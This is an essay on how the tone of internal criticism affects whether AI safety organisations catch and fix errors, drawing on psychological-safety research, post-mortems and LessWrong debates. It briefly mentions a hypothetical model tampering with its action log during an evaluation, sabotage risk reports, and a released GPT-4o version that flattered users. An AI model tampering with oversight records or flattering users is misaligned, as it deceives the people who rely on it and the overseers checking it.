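# How the tone of internal criticism affects error correction in AI safety organisations

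## What tone means and how an organisation corrects an error

Internal criticism is fault-finding by people with inside access to an organisation's work, while someone can still change it. AI safety, the field that tries to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, relies heavily on internal criticism because few outsiders can see an unreleased model or a company's tests of it. People in the field disagree about how colleagues should criticise each other. Some think criticism has to be civil because people otherwise stop offering it and stop admitting mistakes. Others think people act on criticism only if it is blunt. Still others think the manner matters much less than who can fire, fund or overrule whom.

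AI safety organisations include laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which build AI models, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which test them. They also include independent evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests models and reviews companies' safety claims. Researchers from all of these criticise one another's work on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

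Criticism in AI safety organisations can range from a forum comment or a note in the margin of a draft paper to a memo asking executives to hold back a model. The stakes of such memos have risen. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe debates in and around both companies over whether to release future frontier models and whether to train new ones. Multiple employees said they felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

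The most formal kind is the review of a risk report, a document in which a company assesses a model's dangers and its own safeguards. Anthropic has a standing team for such reviews, which its leader called a "second line of defense" in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*. One group runs the evaluations and builds the safeguards, and the stress-testers then look for flaws in the resulting reports before the chief executive makes a final decision with the officer responsible for the company's scaling policy. Anthropic published its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* together with the stress-testers' review and another by METR. Staff whose concerns fit none of these formats can use formal channels, such as the Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) made public in January.

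### Four things that people call harsh

Tone is the manner of a criticism, apart from what it claims and who makes it. Strictly, criticism is harsh only when it is hostile, meaning that it expresses contempt or anger or attacks the person. People often also call criticism harsh when it is blunt, persistent or part of an adversarial role. Blunt criticism states a fault plainly, without softening it or attacking the person. Persistent criticism raises the same fault again after it has been brushed off. An adversarial role is a job or task that requires its holder to look for faults, in whatever tone.

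An invented case shows how far apart these are. A laboratory gives a new model 200 chances to tamper with the log that records its actions. The draft report says that the model tampered in 4 runs, or 2%, which is under the company's limit of 3%. But 120 of the runs crashed before the model ever reached the log, and the scoring script counted every crash as good behaviour. Over the 80 runs that finished, the rate is 5%. An engineer who has spotted this might write any of these:

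- Hedged: "Really nice work! One small thing, and I may be misreading the script: is there any chance that some crashed runs are ending up in the pass column? Probably doesn't change the picture."
- Blunt: "The 2% figure is wrong. 120 of the 200 runs crashed and the script scored them as passes. Over the runs that finished, the rate is 5%, which is above our limit. The conclusion has to change."
- Hostile: "The 2% figure is wrong. 120 of the 200 runs crashed and you scored them as passes, so the real rate is 5%. Did nobody open a single log? An intern would have caught this. I don't see why anyone should believe the rest of what your team puts out."
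- Assigned critic: "I'm the designated reviewer for this report, so it's my job to argue against it. My main objection is that 120 of the 200 runs crashed and the script scored them as passes. Without them the rate is 5%, above our limit."

The blunt and hostile messages contain the same facts about the evaluation. The hostile one adds only the engineer's opinion of the team and perhaps a signal of how much the engineer cares, which some defenders of harshness think is worth having. The hedged message omits the count and the corrected rate, and it gives the reader a reason to do nothing. This is mitigated speech, a warning softened by hints, hedges or questions to avoid giving offence.

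Courtesy alone doesn't cause that loss, since the blunt message could open with "thanks for sharing the draft" and still include every number. A large part of the argument between the civil and blunt camps is therefore about whether, in practice, people trying to be kind can keep the content intact and people allowed to be blunt can avoid contempt.

The assigned critic's message is as plain as the blunt one, but its reader knows that the reviewer had to object to something. That may make the objection both less hurtful and easier to dismiss. This is the reason to distinguish authentic dissent, which is disagreement by someone who holds the opposing view, from devil's advocacy, in which an organisation assigns someone to argue against a proposal whether or not they disagree with it. Experimenters have compared the two. Anthropic's stress-testers resemble devil's advocates but are free to agree.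 In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the speaker described their work on the 2025 report as "basically writing a critique", and said they disputed some of the framings but accepted the conclusion.

Persistence is visible only across several messages. If the engineer sends the blunt version on Monday, hears nothing, sends it again on Wednesday and brings it up at Friday's release meeting, the evaluation team may well remember the week as harsh, even though no line was hostile.

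### Silence, safety and two kinds of conflict

Researchers who study workplaces call speaking up about a problem or an improvement "voice". Its opposite is self-silencing, when people keep a doubt to themselves because of the harm they expect from stating it. Which of these people do depends partly on psychological safety, a team's shared belief that members can admit errors, ask questions and disagree without punishment or humiliation. The team-level definition comes from *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999), which describes the team as "safe for interpersonal risk taking".

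Psych Safety's summary of Edmondson's paper stresses that psychological safety is different from permissiveness, from constant cheerfulness, and from cohesiveness, which can itself suppress disagreement. By this definition, a team can be both very blunt and psychologically safe. Whether bluntness reduces that safety over time is an empirical question.

Task conflict is disagreement about the work, and relationship conflict is personal friction and hostility between colleagues. The hostile message above moves in a few lines from whether a crashed run should count as a pass, which is a task conflict, to whether the evaluation team is competent, which is close to a relationship conflict. Batts (2026), in *Psychological Safety at Work*, describes how harmful conflict can also occur in a polite team. Several members privately doubt a project timeline, but nobody wants to be the naysayer, so the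 plan passes. In teams like this, people raise their real objections afterwards in private messages, which don't reach anyone who could fix the problem. In Batts's other imagined team, a junior analyst objects in the meeting and the lead asks for the data. Both examples are imagined and prove nothing, but they illustrate the difference between a team that is pleasant and one where people feel safe to object.

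A hidden profile is a decision whose right answer appears only when members of a group pool facts that each holds alone. Faults of this kind are the easiest to miss when people stay quiet. Suppose one engineer knows that many runs crashed, and another knows how the script scores a crash. Neither fact looks alarming by itself, and each engineer might not mention a detail that seems too small to bother anyone with.

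### From a fault to a fix

An organisation corrects an error only if someone notices it and speaks up, someone with authority takes the objection seriously, and someone fixes the error. METR's work on an Anthropic report shows these steps in practice.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section with access to some non-public material. Its reviewers noticed that a staff survey in the report gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small, and that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". They wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," which is blunt but not hostile. Anthropic evidently heeded at least some of this criticism, since METR also wrote an *Updated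 Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) to take account of the changes it expected the company to make. METR expected those corrections to appear in a revised report.

This case is about as favourable to correction as one could pick. METR's reviewers don't work for Anthropic, and they agreed from other evidence that the risk was very low, so the correction improved the argument without threatening a release. An employee whose objection would delay a launch finds every step after the first harder.

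Each step can fail. Noticing an error depends on who can look for it. When Anthropic redacted parts of its public sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, it gave the redacted text to the stress-testing team and to its technical employees more broadly, so many more people could read it than in a closed review. Heeding can fail because the objection is unwelcome or unclear. A fix can correct one script and leave the same mistake in five others.

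Speaking up is a matter of degree. In a field study at a consulting firm, Tamme and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, had employees fill in a survey and then talk to an AI interviewer about the same themes. In 20% to 41% of the 44 first interviews, depending on what counts as favourable, the employee had given a favourable rating but later voiced a substantive concern. Even then, employees softened what they said and limited how far they went. A warning softened in this way has still been spoken, but it is easier to ignore at the next step.

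The chance of a correction is the product of the four:

$$P(\text{corrected}) = P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{spoken}) \times P(\text{heeded}) \times P(\text{fixed})$$

Each factor is conditional on the one before it, so "heeded" means the chance that someone heeds an objection a colleague has raised. The formula therefore doesn't require the steps to be independent.

### An example with invented numbers

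All the numbers here are made up. Suppose people notice 80% of faults, and once a decision-maker accepts an objection, the fix works 90% of the time. In a soft culture, nearly everyone who sees a fault mentions it, but so gently that the listener often lets it pass. In a harsh culture, the listener is more likely to accept an objection, but fewer people raise one.

| Culture | Noticed | Spoken | Heeded | Fixed | Corrected |
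|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | about 26% |
| Harsh, half stay silent | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | about 22% |
| Harsh, fewer stay silent | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | about 30% |

Noticing and fixing are the same in every row, so the cultures differ only in the share of people who speak up about a fault they notice, multiplied by the share of those criticisms that are heeded. The harsh culture matches the soft one when 60% of those who notice a fault speak up. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore back opposite policies if one thinks harshness silences a third of potential critics and the other thinks it silences half. They disagree about how much harshness discourages criticism relative to how much it makes people heed it.

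The result also depends on things the table holds fixed. If harshness rattles people enough to cut the chance of noticing a fault from 0.8 to 0.7, the third row falls from 30% to about 26% and its advantage nearly disappears. Having more witnesses, however, favours the harsh cultures. If three people notice a fault whenever one does, and each independently has a 50% chance of speaking, at least one speaks 87.5% of the time. Even the harsher of the two harsh cultures then corrects about 38% of faults, against 29% for the soft one. The assumption of independence probably overstates how often someone speaks, since whatever frightens one witness probably frightens all three. Silence should therefore do most harm where only one person holds the crucial fact, as in a hidden profile.

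A culture that was blunt without being hostile might do better than any row in the table. With speaking at 0.8 and heeding at 0.6, it would correct about 35% of errors. Everyone in the dispute would accept such a culture, but an organisation may not be able to sustain it and may slide towards hedging or contempt.

Counting only corrections leaves out the work of checking objections that turn out to be wrong. For every hundred real faults, the harsh culture in the third row fixes about four more than the soft one. If it also produces 40 extra mistaken objections, and each takes a day to rule out, each additional fault fixed takes roughly nine days of work. That is a small effort to catch a model wrongly passed as safe, but far too much for a mislabelled chart. It can also be hard to tell which objections were mistaken. Anthropic's report team largely agreed with the two reviews of its 2025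 sabotage report but did not endorse every concern in them, and thought that more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements.

### What anyone has measured

Most of the evidence that could show how large these factors are comes from outside AI. Experimenters can vary tone or role while keeping everything else the same, but the tasks are usually short and little is at stake afterwards. Surveys and field studies of working teams involve real stakes, but it is hard to tell from them whether a good climate causes good work or results from it. Accident investigators in aviation and medicine reconstruct in detail who said what before a disaster, but they mostly leave out cases where an equally timid warning worked.

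As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured the tone of criticism inside an AI safety organisation or linked it to errors found or fixed. Measuring tone is feasible, since researchers have done it for software. The closest analogue is *The "Shut the f\*\*k up" Phenomenon* (2021), a study of open-source code review. It sorted emails in which programmers discussed rejected patches by 16 features of tone, seven of them uncivil, such as mocking, impatience and name calling. Most emails were purely technical, but two thirds of the rest contained something uncivil. Rejected patches probably provoke the worst tempers, so this share is a poor guide to code review in general, but the same method could be used on comments on a draft evaluation. *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) later surveyed people who write research software. One respondent described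 "highly antagonistic" reviews, while reviewers most often complained that people misunderstood their criticism, and the same comment could easily lead to both complaints.

The available numbers on AI workers are about silence. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. The poll is the agency's own and covers AI workers in general, so it deserves little weight as an estimate for safety teams. The reasons people gave are more interesting, since 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity, which are concerns about career and money rather than rude colleagues.

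Interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) suggest the opposite. Every participant from a frontier company reported regular internal discussion of AI systems that improve themselves, and they said these conversations were encouraged. The two findings could both be true, because talking about a risk in general is much easier than telling a colleague that next week's report is wrong.

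Ratings of company policy are also weak evidence of how staff criticise each other. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI, the developer of the Grok models, 75% for "speak-up culture", based on the whistleblower protections in its published framework. Staff may talk to each other quite differently from what that document suggests.

Better data may be on the way. In *Prestige Tax*, James-Hartree (2026) asked junior researchers at safety organisations to take a short survey on whether they stay quiet because of rank. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has been surveying staff at the frontier laboratories with Coventry University about barriers to speaking up, and has promised a report. Neither seems to have published results. The companies may know more. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models, in the *Safety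 & Security Chapter* that the Future of Life Institute hosts online, lists anonymous surveys that find staff comfortable raising concerns as one sign of a healthy risk culture. Any company that runs such surveys has at least a rough figure for the second step of the chain, though none appears to have released one.

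## The case for civil criticism

People who want criticism to be civil worry mostly about that second step, speaking up. The first person to see a fault is usually whoever works closest to it, such as the engineer who wrote the scoring script or the contractor who reads the transcripts, and quite often that person also caused it. Managers will probably find out only if that person decides to tell them.

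People have good reasons not to admit mistakes. In her 1999 paper on work teams, Edmondson pointed out that people who admit an error or ask for help risk looking incompetent, sometimes to the same people who decide on promotions, raises and project assignments. Most of the benefit of an admission goes to the team rather than to the person taking that risk.

Contempt makes it harder for everyone who sees it to admit a mistake. If an engineer is told "an intern would have caught this" in a channel with forty members, everyone else in the channel also learns what can happen when a mistake comes out. UNLEASH's *Psychological safety gaps are quietly breaking workplace AI* (2026), an opinion piece about companies that use AI tools, similarly argues that employees watch what happens to the first few people who report a problem, and that one public reprimand can outweigh months of official messages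 about openness.

A simple model shows whom contempt is likely to silence. Suppose that someone who raises a real fault gains *b*, someone who raises a false alarm loses *c*, and *p* is the chance that the objection is right. Speaking up is worthwhile when

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

With *b* at 1 and *c* at 0.5, people speak up once they are at least one-third confident. If contempt raises *c* to 3, they wait until they are three-quarters confident. An engineer who is 60% confident that crashed runs are being recorded as passes would therefore mention it when *c* is 0.5 but not when it is 3. The higher threshold also screens out weak objections, but that isn't worth missing plausible doubts about a safety test.

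The model leaves out people who have found their own mistake. They know they are right, and they pay for speaking anyway. If the civil camp is correct, contempt should suppress these admissions most of all. (Whether rudeness also makes people worse at finding faults is a separate question, which experimenters have tested directly.)

### More errors in the better-led units

The research behind this view began with Edmondson (1996), *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, which compared drug errors across eight units in two urban teaching hospitals. It opens with the case of a heart-surgery patient who had a bag of lidocaine hanging instead of heparin, a drug that prevents clots. At least six professionals had shared responsibility for the patient's care before an evening nurse noticed. Edmondson wanted to know whether some teams are better than others at catching such errors. She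 expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, and the result surprised her.

For six months, trained investigators read patients' charts every day, visited the units and collected confidential written reports. They counted preventable errors that had harmed a patient and errors that could have. The rate ranged from 2.3 per thousand patient days in one unit to 23.7 in another. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists returned a survey about their unit. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, then observed and interviewed people in each of the eight units and ranked the units on how openly people discussed mistakes.

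The units with better ratings had more detected errors. Detected errors correlated at .74 with ratings of the nurse manager's coaching and at .76 with ratings of the unit's performance, where 1 means two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The second researcher's ranking also matched the order of the error rates, except for one unit out of place.

Edmondson's explanation for the higher detected error rates under good managers is that their staff hide fewer mistakes, rather than make more. The detected rate is the real rate multiplied by the share of errors that comes to light, so a unit that makes 12 errors and reveals 9 will look worse than one that makes 30 and reveals 5.

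Some details of the data favour her reading. The correlation with coaching was .79 for errors known only because someone had volunteered them, and .31 for errors that the investigators also found in the charts. If the well-led units really made more mistakes, the two correlations should have been similar. Unpreventable harmful drug reactions were unrelated to how staff rated their unit, which makes it less likely that the well-led units simply had sicker patients or more zealous investigators.

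Staff also described working in the punitive and open units very differently. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes another nurse from a punitive unit who felt "like a two-year-old who had been bad". In the open units, managers discussed their own mistakes with staff.

Still, the study covered only eight units, so the gap between .79 and .31 could easily be chance. The most direct measure, a score for willingness to report, had a correlation of .55 with detected errors, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson wrote that actual and detected errors are "confounded inextricably" in data like these. The study is decent evidence that people hide errors from punitive managers, but it can't show that open units go on to make fewer errors.

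An AI laboratory has the same measurement problem in a worse form, because it's unlikely to have outside investigators reading an evaluation team's logs every day for half a year. If it praised the team that reported the fewest bugs, it might well be praising the team that hides the most. The hospital results also suggest looking at each team separately. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that the differences were between small work groups, including wards of the same hospital, so a company with a good average could still have one frightened team.

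### Studies of teams at work

For a 1999 study, Edmondson turned from hospitals to an office-furniture maker with about 5,000 employees. She surveyed 427 members of 51 teams, in areas including sales, production and product development, and 135 managers outside the teams who received their work. Members rated statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you". They also rated their team's learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback, asking for help and setting aside time to improve how the team worked.

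Teams with more psychological safety reported more learning behaviour, with a correlation of .80. Some of that correlation must come from the same people answering both sets of questions, but it was still .60 when outside managers rated the learning. Psychological safety also correlated .47 with the managers' ratings of performance. Once Edmondson accounted for learning behaviour, safety no longer predicted performance, which fits her theory that safety improves performance by letting people learn.

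One unsafe team in her interviews, a product-development team, had misjudged its assignment. A member explained that colleagues had wanted to carry it out without questioning it because they were "worried about getting their hands slapped". But nobody in this study counted errors. The managers' ratings of learning and performance also correlated at .81, so they barely distinguished the two.

Many researchers have since used the idea. The largest meta-analysis, by Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, pooled 136 samples with over 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. These are its main correlations for individuals, after the usual correction for measurement error:

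| Outcome | Correlation with psychological safety |
|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | .62 |
| Job satisfaction | .53 |
| Information sharing | .52 |
| Task performance, subjective ratings | .40 |
| Voice | .31 |
| Task performance, objective measures | .07 |

The outcomes don't include error reporting or error correction. The closest to error reporting is voice, and its link of .31 is real but much weaker than the link with satisfaction. The figure for objective performance is close to zero, although it includes measures such as course grades that have little to do with catching mistakes.

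The larger correlations probably overstate the support for the theory. Only 13% of the correlations came from studies in which different people rated psychological safety and the outcome. Correlations were 27% higher when the same people rated both at the same time than when different people rated them at different times. Published studies also found a much stronger correlation between psychological safety and task performance (.54) than unpublished ones (.19). A newer meta-analysis, *Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* (2024), covers how researchers measure psychological safety rather than its outcomes, and notes that they have little consensus on how to measure it.

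*Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues, 2025) is the best summary of the evidence on actual harm. The reviewers looked for healthcare studies that used objective outcomes, such as infections, injuries, reported errors and skipped checklist steps, and found nine. Five showed a significant relationship of some kind between psychological safety and these outcomes, but the reviewers could draw no clear conclusion.

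Studies have found both more and fewer reported errors in safer teams. Edmondson found more, while Leroy and colleagues, who surveyed Belgian nurses, and Brimhall and colleagues, who studied 47 workgroups in an American hospital, found fewer. Both results can fit the theory, since more reports could mean honesty and fewer could mean that the team has learned. This makes the theory hard to test without an independent count of the errors. An AI laboratory could plant harmless faults in its own evaluations and see how many of them people report, which a hospital ward could not do with drugs.

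Two results from a radiation oncology department fit the case for civil criticism less well. Jung and colleagues found that physicians felt safer than any other profession there, yet used the incident-reporting system less than colleagues who felt less safe. Perhaps physicians felt safe because of their status, which gave them no particular reason to file reports. Staff also read five versions of a near miss, and the closer the event came to causing harm, the more feeling safe affected whether they would report it. This is discouraging for AI safety, where much of the value of speaking up comes from mentioning small oddities early.

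### Can an organisation make people feel safer?

In all these surveys, people may feel safe because the work is going well, since a successful team has less to fear from admitting a mistake. Edmondson had outsiders rate the performance, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. Randomised trials can at least show what makes people feel safe.

*Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) reports the largest of these experiments, with about 1,000 teams and over 7,000 employees at the drug company Sandoz/Novartis. For six weeks, one group of managers received emails encouraging weekly one-to-one meetings about what mattered to each employee as a person. A second group was encouraged to use the meetings to remove obstacles to employees' work. The control group was told only that the company was studying meeting habits.

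The meetings about personal needs raised team safety by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale, or about 0.16 standard deviations. Teams that had started in the lowest third gained 4.4 points. The meetings about obstacles had no clear effect overall but helped teams that had started in the middle. These are respectable results for a few emails that managers could ignore. But the team score came from two statements, about feeling safe to share feedback with colleagues and about the team valuing different perspectives. Employees also rated whether they felt free to speak their mind in the company without fear of negative consequences. That rating did not change, and it matters most for a warning that has to leave the team. According to the 2025 version of the abstract by Castro and colleagues, employees also came to see their teams as more innovative, which is again a perception.

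Kobayashi (2025), in *Effectiveness of a Group-Based Psychological Safety Intervention to Prevent Workplace Bullying*, took the opposite approach and trained the people who might speak. At a Japanese pharmaceutical plant, randomly assigned departments received a three-hour session on coping with interpersonal stress and on stating requests and disagreements clearly. Over the next six months, their employees felt safer with their supervisors and teams, reported less bullying and later said that they consulted others more. The design was based partly on earlier research suggesting that Japanese workers often don't give their opinions even when they have permission to. People who favour blunt criticism might also like this trial, because some of the training was in speaking plainly.

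Neither trial measured whether anyone reported or fixed an error. The closest evidence comes from a smaller, non-randomised study in which Ridley and colleagues followed about 70 operating-room clinicians through teamwork training. According to *Antecedents of Workplace Psychological Safety in Public Safety and Frontline Healthcare*, a 2025 review by Montgomery and colleagues, the clinicians got significantly better at speaking up and error rates tended to fall, but scores for psychological safety did not change significantly. If that pattern held up, it would suggest that practice at speaking up can help even when people don't feel safer.

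The studies differ a lot in what they can say about correcting errors:

| Study | Sample | Outcomes | Any errors counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edmondson, hospitals | 8 units | Detected drug errors | Yes, but real and reported errors are mixed together |
| Edmondson, work teams | 51 teams | Learning behaviour and performance, as rated by members and managers | No |
| Frazier and colleagues | 136 samples | Voice, learning, satisfaction, performance | No |
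| Montgomery and colleagues | 9 healthcare studies | Reported errors, infections, injuries, checklist use | Yes, with conflicting results |
| Castro and colleagues | About 1,000 teams | Felt safety, opinions of the manager and company | No |
| Kobayashi | 368 employees | Felt safety, bullying, consultation, engagement | No |

Of these groups, the Novartis employees probably resemble AI safety staff most, since many of them did non-routine analytical work. Even they resemble AI safety researchers only loosely, because those researchers criticise each other in writing, partly in public, and may be able to find another job more easily than a nurse could.

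### Too much safety, or the wrong kind

Some researchers think that a team can have too much psychological safety. In work that Montgomery and colleagues summarise, Eldor and colleagues found that a very strong climate of psychological safety could lower nurses' performance on routine tasks, perhaps because it distracted them or encouraged them to experiment. Edmondson had already written in 1999 that learning takes time and may lead nowhere, so it could make a team less efficient if its work is repetitive and needs little improvement.

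This probably matters less for AI safety than for a hospital ward, because so much of the work is new. But it still matters for routine work, such as scoring transcripts against a fixed rubric or running the same test on every version of a model, where someone who feels free to improvise halfway through will ruin the comparison. Teams doing that work need people to feel safe proposing a change to the procedure and to follow the existing one in the meantime.

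Frazier and colleagues cite a study by Pearsall and Ellis, which found that teams high in both psychological safety and utilitarianism were more likely to cheat. This is probably because members can suggest cheating without fearing what the others will think. The finding is relevant to AI safety because utilitarian views are fairly common in the field, but one study of cheating is weak evidence about any particular laboratory.

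A more common complaint is that people take "safe" to mean "comfortable". A manager who has been to the training might decide that nobody should ever feel bad in a meeting, and start to see a blunt statement that an evaluation is wrong as a breach of the rules. Critics can also get in trouble for a colleague's hurt feelings, whatever they wrote.

Edmondson answers that this objection gets the idea wrong, because the safety she defined protects the person who says the evaluation is wrong. The behaviours she looked for in 1999 included constructive conflict, and her example was a team leader whose colleagues "bring conflict up directly; they don't let it fester". The open hospital units also took errors seriously, and for one nurse these high standards were the reason to report. She explained that mistakes were serious because the drugs were so toxic, "so you're never afraid to tell the Nurse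 Manager".

In later writing for managers, Edmondson treated psychological safety and standards as separate scales. A team with high safety and low standards is in a comfort zone, a team with high standards and low safety is anxious, and the aim is to be high on both. This doesn't tell a manager what to do when a blunt remark makes one person feel less able to speak up and another more able. The surveys don't help much either, because they measure whether people feel safe, not how their colleagues phrase criticism.

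### How a blameless post-mortem works

The civil camp's ideas take their most practical form in the blameless post-mortem, a review that tries to explain a failure without punishing anyone for it. The practice is common in software companies, and Google is especially associated with it. The invented evaluation in which a script counted 120 crashed runs as passes shows how one might go:

1. Someone reports the fault. The manager who hears of it thanks them, withdraws the draft and tells anyone who has relied on the 2% figure.
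2. One person writes a timeline from the logs and from interviews, covering when the runs crashed, how the script scored them and who read the totals. The timeline refers to people by role.
3. The group asks why each step seemed reasonable at the time. Perhaps the engineer copied the script from an older test in which crashes were rare, and the reviewer saw only the final percentage.
4. They agree on fixes that don't rely on people being more careful, each with an owner and a deadline. The script gets a separate category for crashes, a warning appears when more than 5% of runs fail, and someone rescores the older evaluations that used the same code.
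5. People outside the team check the write-up, and then everyone who runs evaluations gets to read it.
6. A few weeks later, someone confirms that the owners made the fixes and that the fault hasn't come back.

The write-up would still say plainly that the 2% figure was wrong and that the real rate was over the company's limit. It would not judge the engineer, who knows the most about how the script came to be that way and will be more forthcoming if the answers can't be used in a performance review. The fourth step also catches copies of the mistake, which a reprimand would not.

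UNLEASH recommends this kind of review for mistakes with AI tools, and suggests looking at workload, incentives, training and unclear policies as possible causes. It also recommends that staff report near misses. In its example, an employee uses a chatbot to draft a sensitive message, notices that the model has invented a policy, and rewrites the text without telling anyone. The company learns nothing from the error because it caused no harm and nobody reported it. As in Edmondson's hospitals, a rise in reports could be good news, and a sudden absence of them deserves a closer look.

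Blameless reviews suit slips better than they suit decisions. UNLEASH sensibly excludes fraud, retaliation and repeated disregard for clear safeguards, but other cases are harder. Someone may make the same honest mistake four times, or a director may have read the warning and released the model anyway to meet a deadline. Reviewers who attribute the director's decision to "process" have missed the cause.

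In 2025 OpenAI published a post-mortem explaining how it had released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and Anthropic published one describing three infrastructure bugs that had made Claude's answers worse. Both companies wrote about tests and systems and didn't single out employees for blame. Any company would probably do the same in public, so this is weak evidence of how colleagues treat whoever made the mistake.

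### A version from LessWrong

People close to AI safety have also argued for limits on how members criticise and argue. The LessWrong post *Appeal to Consequence, Value Tensions, And Robust Organizations* does so through an invented dialogue. John keeps steering conversations in a shared space towards the claim that everyone should be vegan, and Jill, who runs the space, asks him to tone it down. She accepts that his arguments aren't false and that he thinks them relevant, but she objects that the topic keeps going badly and is driving away the smart people the community wants to attract.

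John replies that a community built on seeking the truth can't start silencing people because of feelings, and that Jill's rule would let anyone suppress an argument by disliking it. Jill points to three safeguards. The community records such conversations and shares them with all members, so they can see if she abuses her position. Anyone can hold her to the same values. And John can use a side room that follows Crocker's Rules, under which people agree to be spoken to bluntly and not take offence.

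Jill objects mostly to John's persistence, since he isn't hostile and she never says that he is. But her reasoning is the same as the civil camp's. A true contribution can still do the group more harm than good if it makes people leave, and a similar worry later figured in LessWrong's decision to ban one prolific critic. The side room is a useful addition because it lets people choose. One commenter generalised this, arguing that adversarial methods have a place in the search for truth but only if everyone involved consents. A laboratory could copy this by letting authors mark a draft as open to blunt review, though a junior researcher whose manager always ticks that box may not feel free to leave it blank.

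Other commenters doubted that the organisation would work. One argued that a group with a shared goal doesn't exist to balance its members' needs. If John believes that veganism is crucial to everything the community is trying to do, he is arguing for everyone's sake, and the community should find out whether he is correct. The same applies to a safety researcher who won't drop an objection to a release. The commenter would rather reward people for helping the project, so that conceding a point earns respect, and deal with hurt feelings only as far as the project allows.

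Another commenter asked whether the community also records how Jill decides whom to sit down with. They then imagined a member called Jezebel who, when told she is putting her own needs first, politely replies that she has already considered everyone's needs and is doing the right thing. The reply was that Jezebel and the people who complained would talk until each could state the other's view, and that if they still disagreed, Jill would decide and explain why. When the commenter asked what would happen if Jill ruled against Jezebel and she still disagreed, the answer was that it would depend on the context.

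## The case for blunt criticism

A fault can go uncorrected because the person who mentioned it did so too gently for anyone to take it as a warning. People who favour blunt criticism think this happens constantly among colleagues who like each other, because being polite about a mistake means making it sound smaller or less certain than it is. They also think an author learns most from a critic who won't let a weak point pass, since most readers back off once they see that the author is attached to it.

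### The friend who kept saying no

Zack M. Davis, who has written over 100 posts for LessWrong, argues for blunt criticism at length in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026), his protest against the forum's ban of his friend Achmiz. Some years earlier, readers had misunderstood the conclusion of a post that Davis had worked on for months, so he emailed Achmiz for help. The passage relied on an analogy that Davis loved. Achmiz told him that a rewrite was still confusing, listened to a longer explanation, pointed out where the analogy failed, and kept rejecting it until Davis cut it. Davis thinks the final version was less engaging but clear. He suspects that many people would have noticed how fond he was of the analogy and "mercifully" told him what he wanted to hear.

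The same thing happened with the 2026 essay. Davis wanted to include an impassioned speech adapted from an 1890 defence of a jailed publisher, and Achmiz called it overwrought. Davis tried it again in a later draft, Achmiz objected again, and Davis concluded that he was right. (He then printed much of the speech in a footnote.)

These stories are good evidence that persistence can help a writer. But Achmiz was criticising a friend, and Davis had emailed him for help with the first passage, so the stories are weaker evidence of how an author will take the same treatment from a stranger in a public thread.

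LessWrong's chief moderator, Oliver Habryka, described two common opinions of the forum. Some people value it because it forces them to get their arguments together, while others find posting unrewarding because commenters tear apart some minor point. Davis replies that nobody can have the benefit without the criticism, because a public forum can force good arguments by "only one means", which is for commenters to point out everything that a post gets wrong. He argues that even a minor error might mislead a reader, and asks why an author would include a point too unimportant to correct.

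He overstates this a little, since a failed replication or a lost bet can also force an author to think again. The bigger difficulty is limited attention. Davis says that a forum won't run out of paper, but a team with a release meeting on Friday can run out of time. If a reviewer lists thirty faults in a draft safety report in the same flat tone, the crashed runs that invalidate its main result might be seventeenth on the list. The reviewer can avoid this by listing every fault but putting those that change the conclusion first.

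Habryka also worried that questions take much less effort to ask than to answer, so a determined critic could overwhelm an author with them. Davis answers that an honest author should be glad of any question that exposes a real flaw, and that readers can vote down the bad ones. He adds that nobody should treat an unanswered question as a defeat, but elsewhere in the essay he defends readers who take an author's silence as some evidence that the author has no answer. Both points are reasonable, but together they mean that ignoring a question can still count against an author. How strong the silence is as evidence depends on how often busy authors ignore good questions, which is probably very often.

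Others who share Davis's view object to the common demand that criticism be constructive. They argue that if critics have to bring a solution, nobody hears about the problems that are hardest to solve. This seems right for AI safety, where a researcher may see that a test doesn't measure deception but not know what would.

Davis argues that a comment can hurt and still be true and relevant, so the hurt is no reason to object to it. He regards taking criticism as a skill that people can and should train. Advocates of civil criticism can accept all of this and still worry about how many people will stop speaking up before they develop that skill.

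The case for blunt criticism does not extend to contempt. Davis writes that he usually keeps his low opinion of other users out of his comments, partly because it would be rude but mainly because it would be off-topic. He also prefers a question such as "Could you cite some such cases?" to an accusation that the author is bluffing, because the author might not be. In a 2025 argument about moderation, he wrote of "pathetic cry-bullying", and Habryka warned him about it. In the essay he restates the point without the scorn, saying that people should be able to tolerate a critic thinking less of them for not answering a question. The milder version is clearer, and the insult seems to have added nothing.

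### Crocker's Rules

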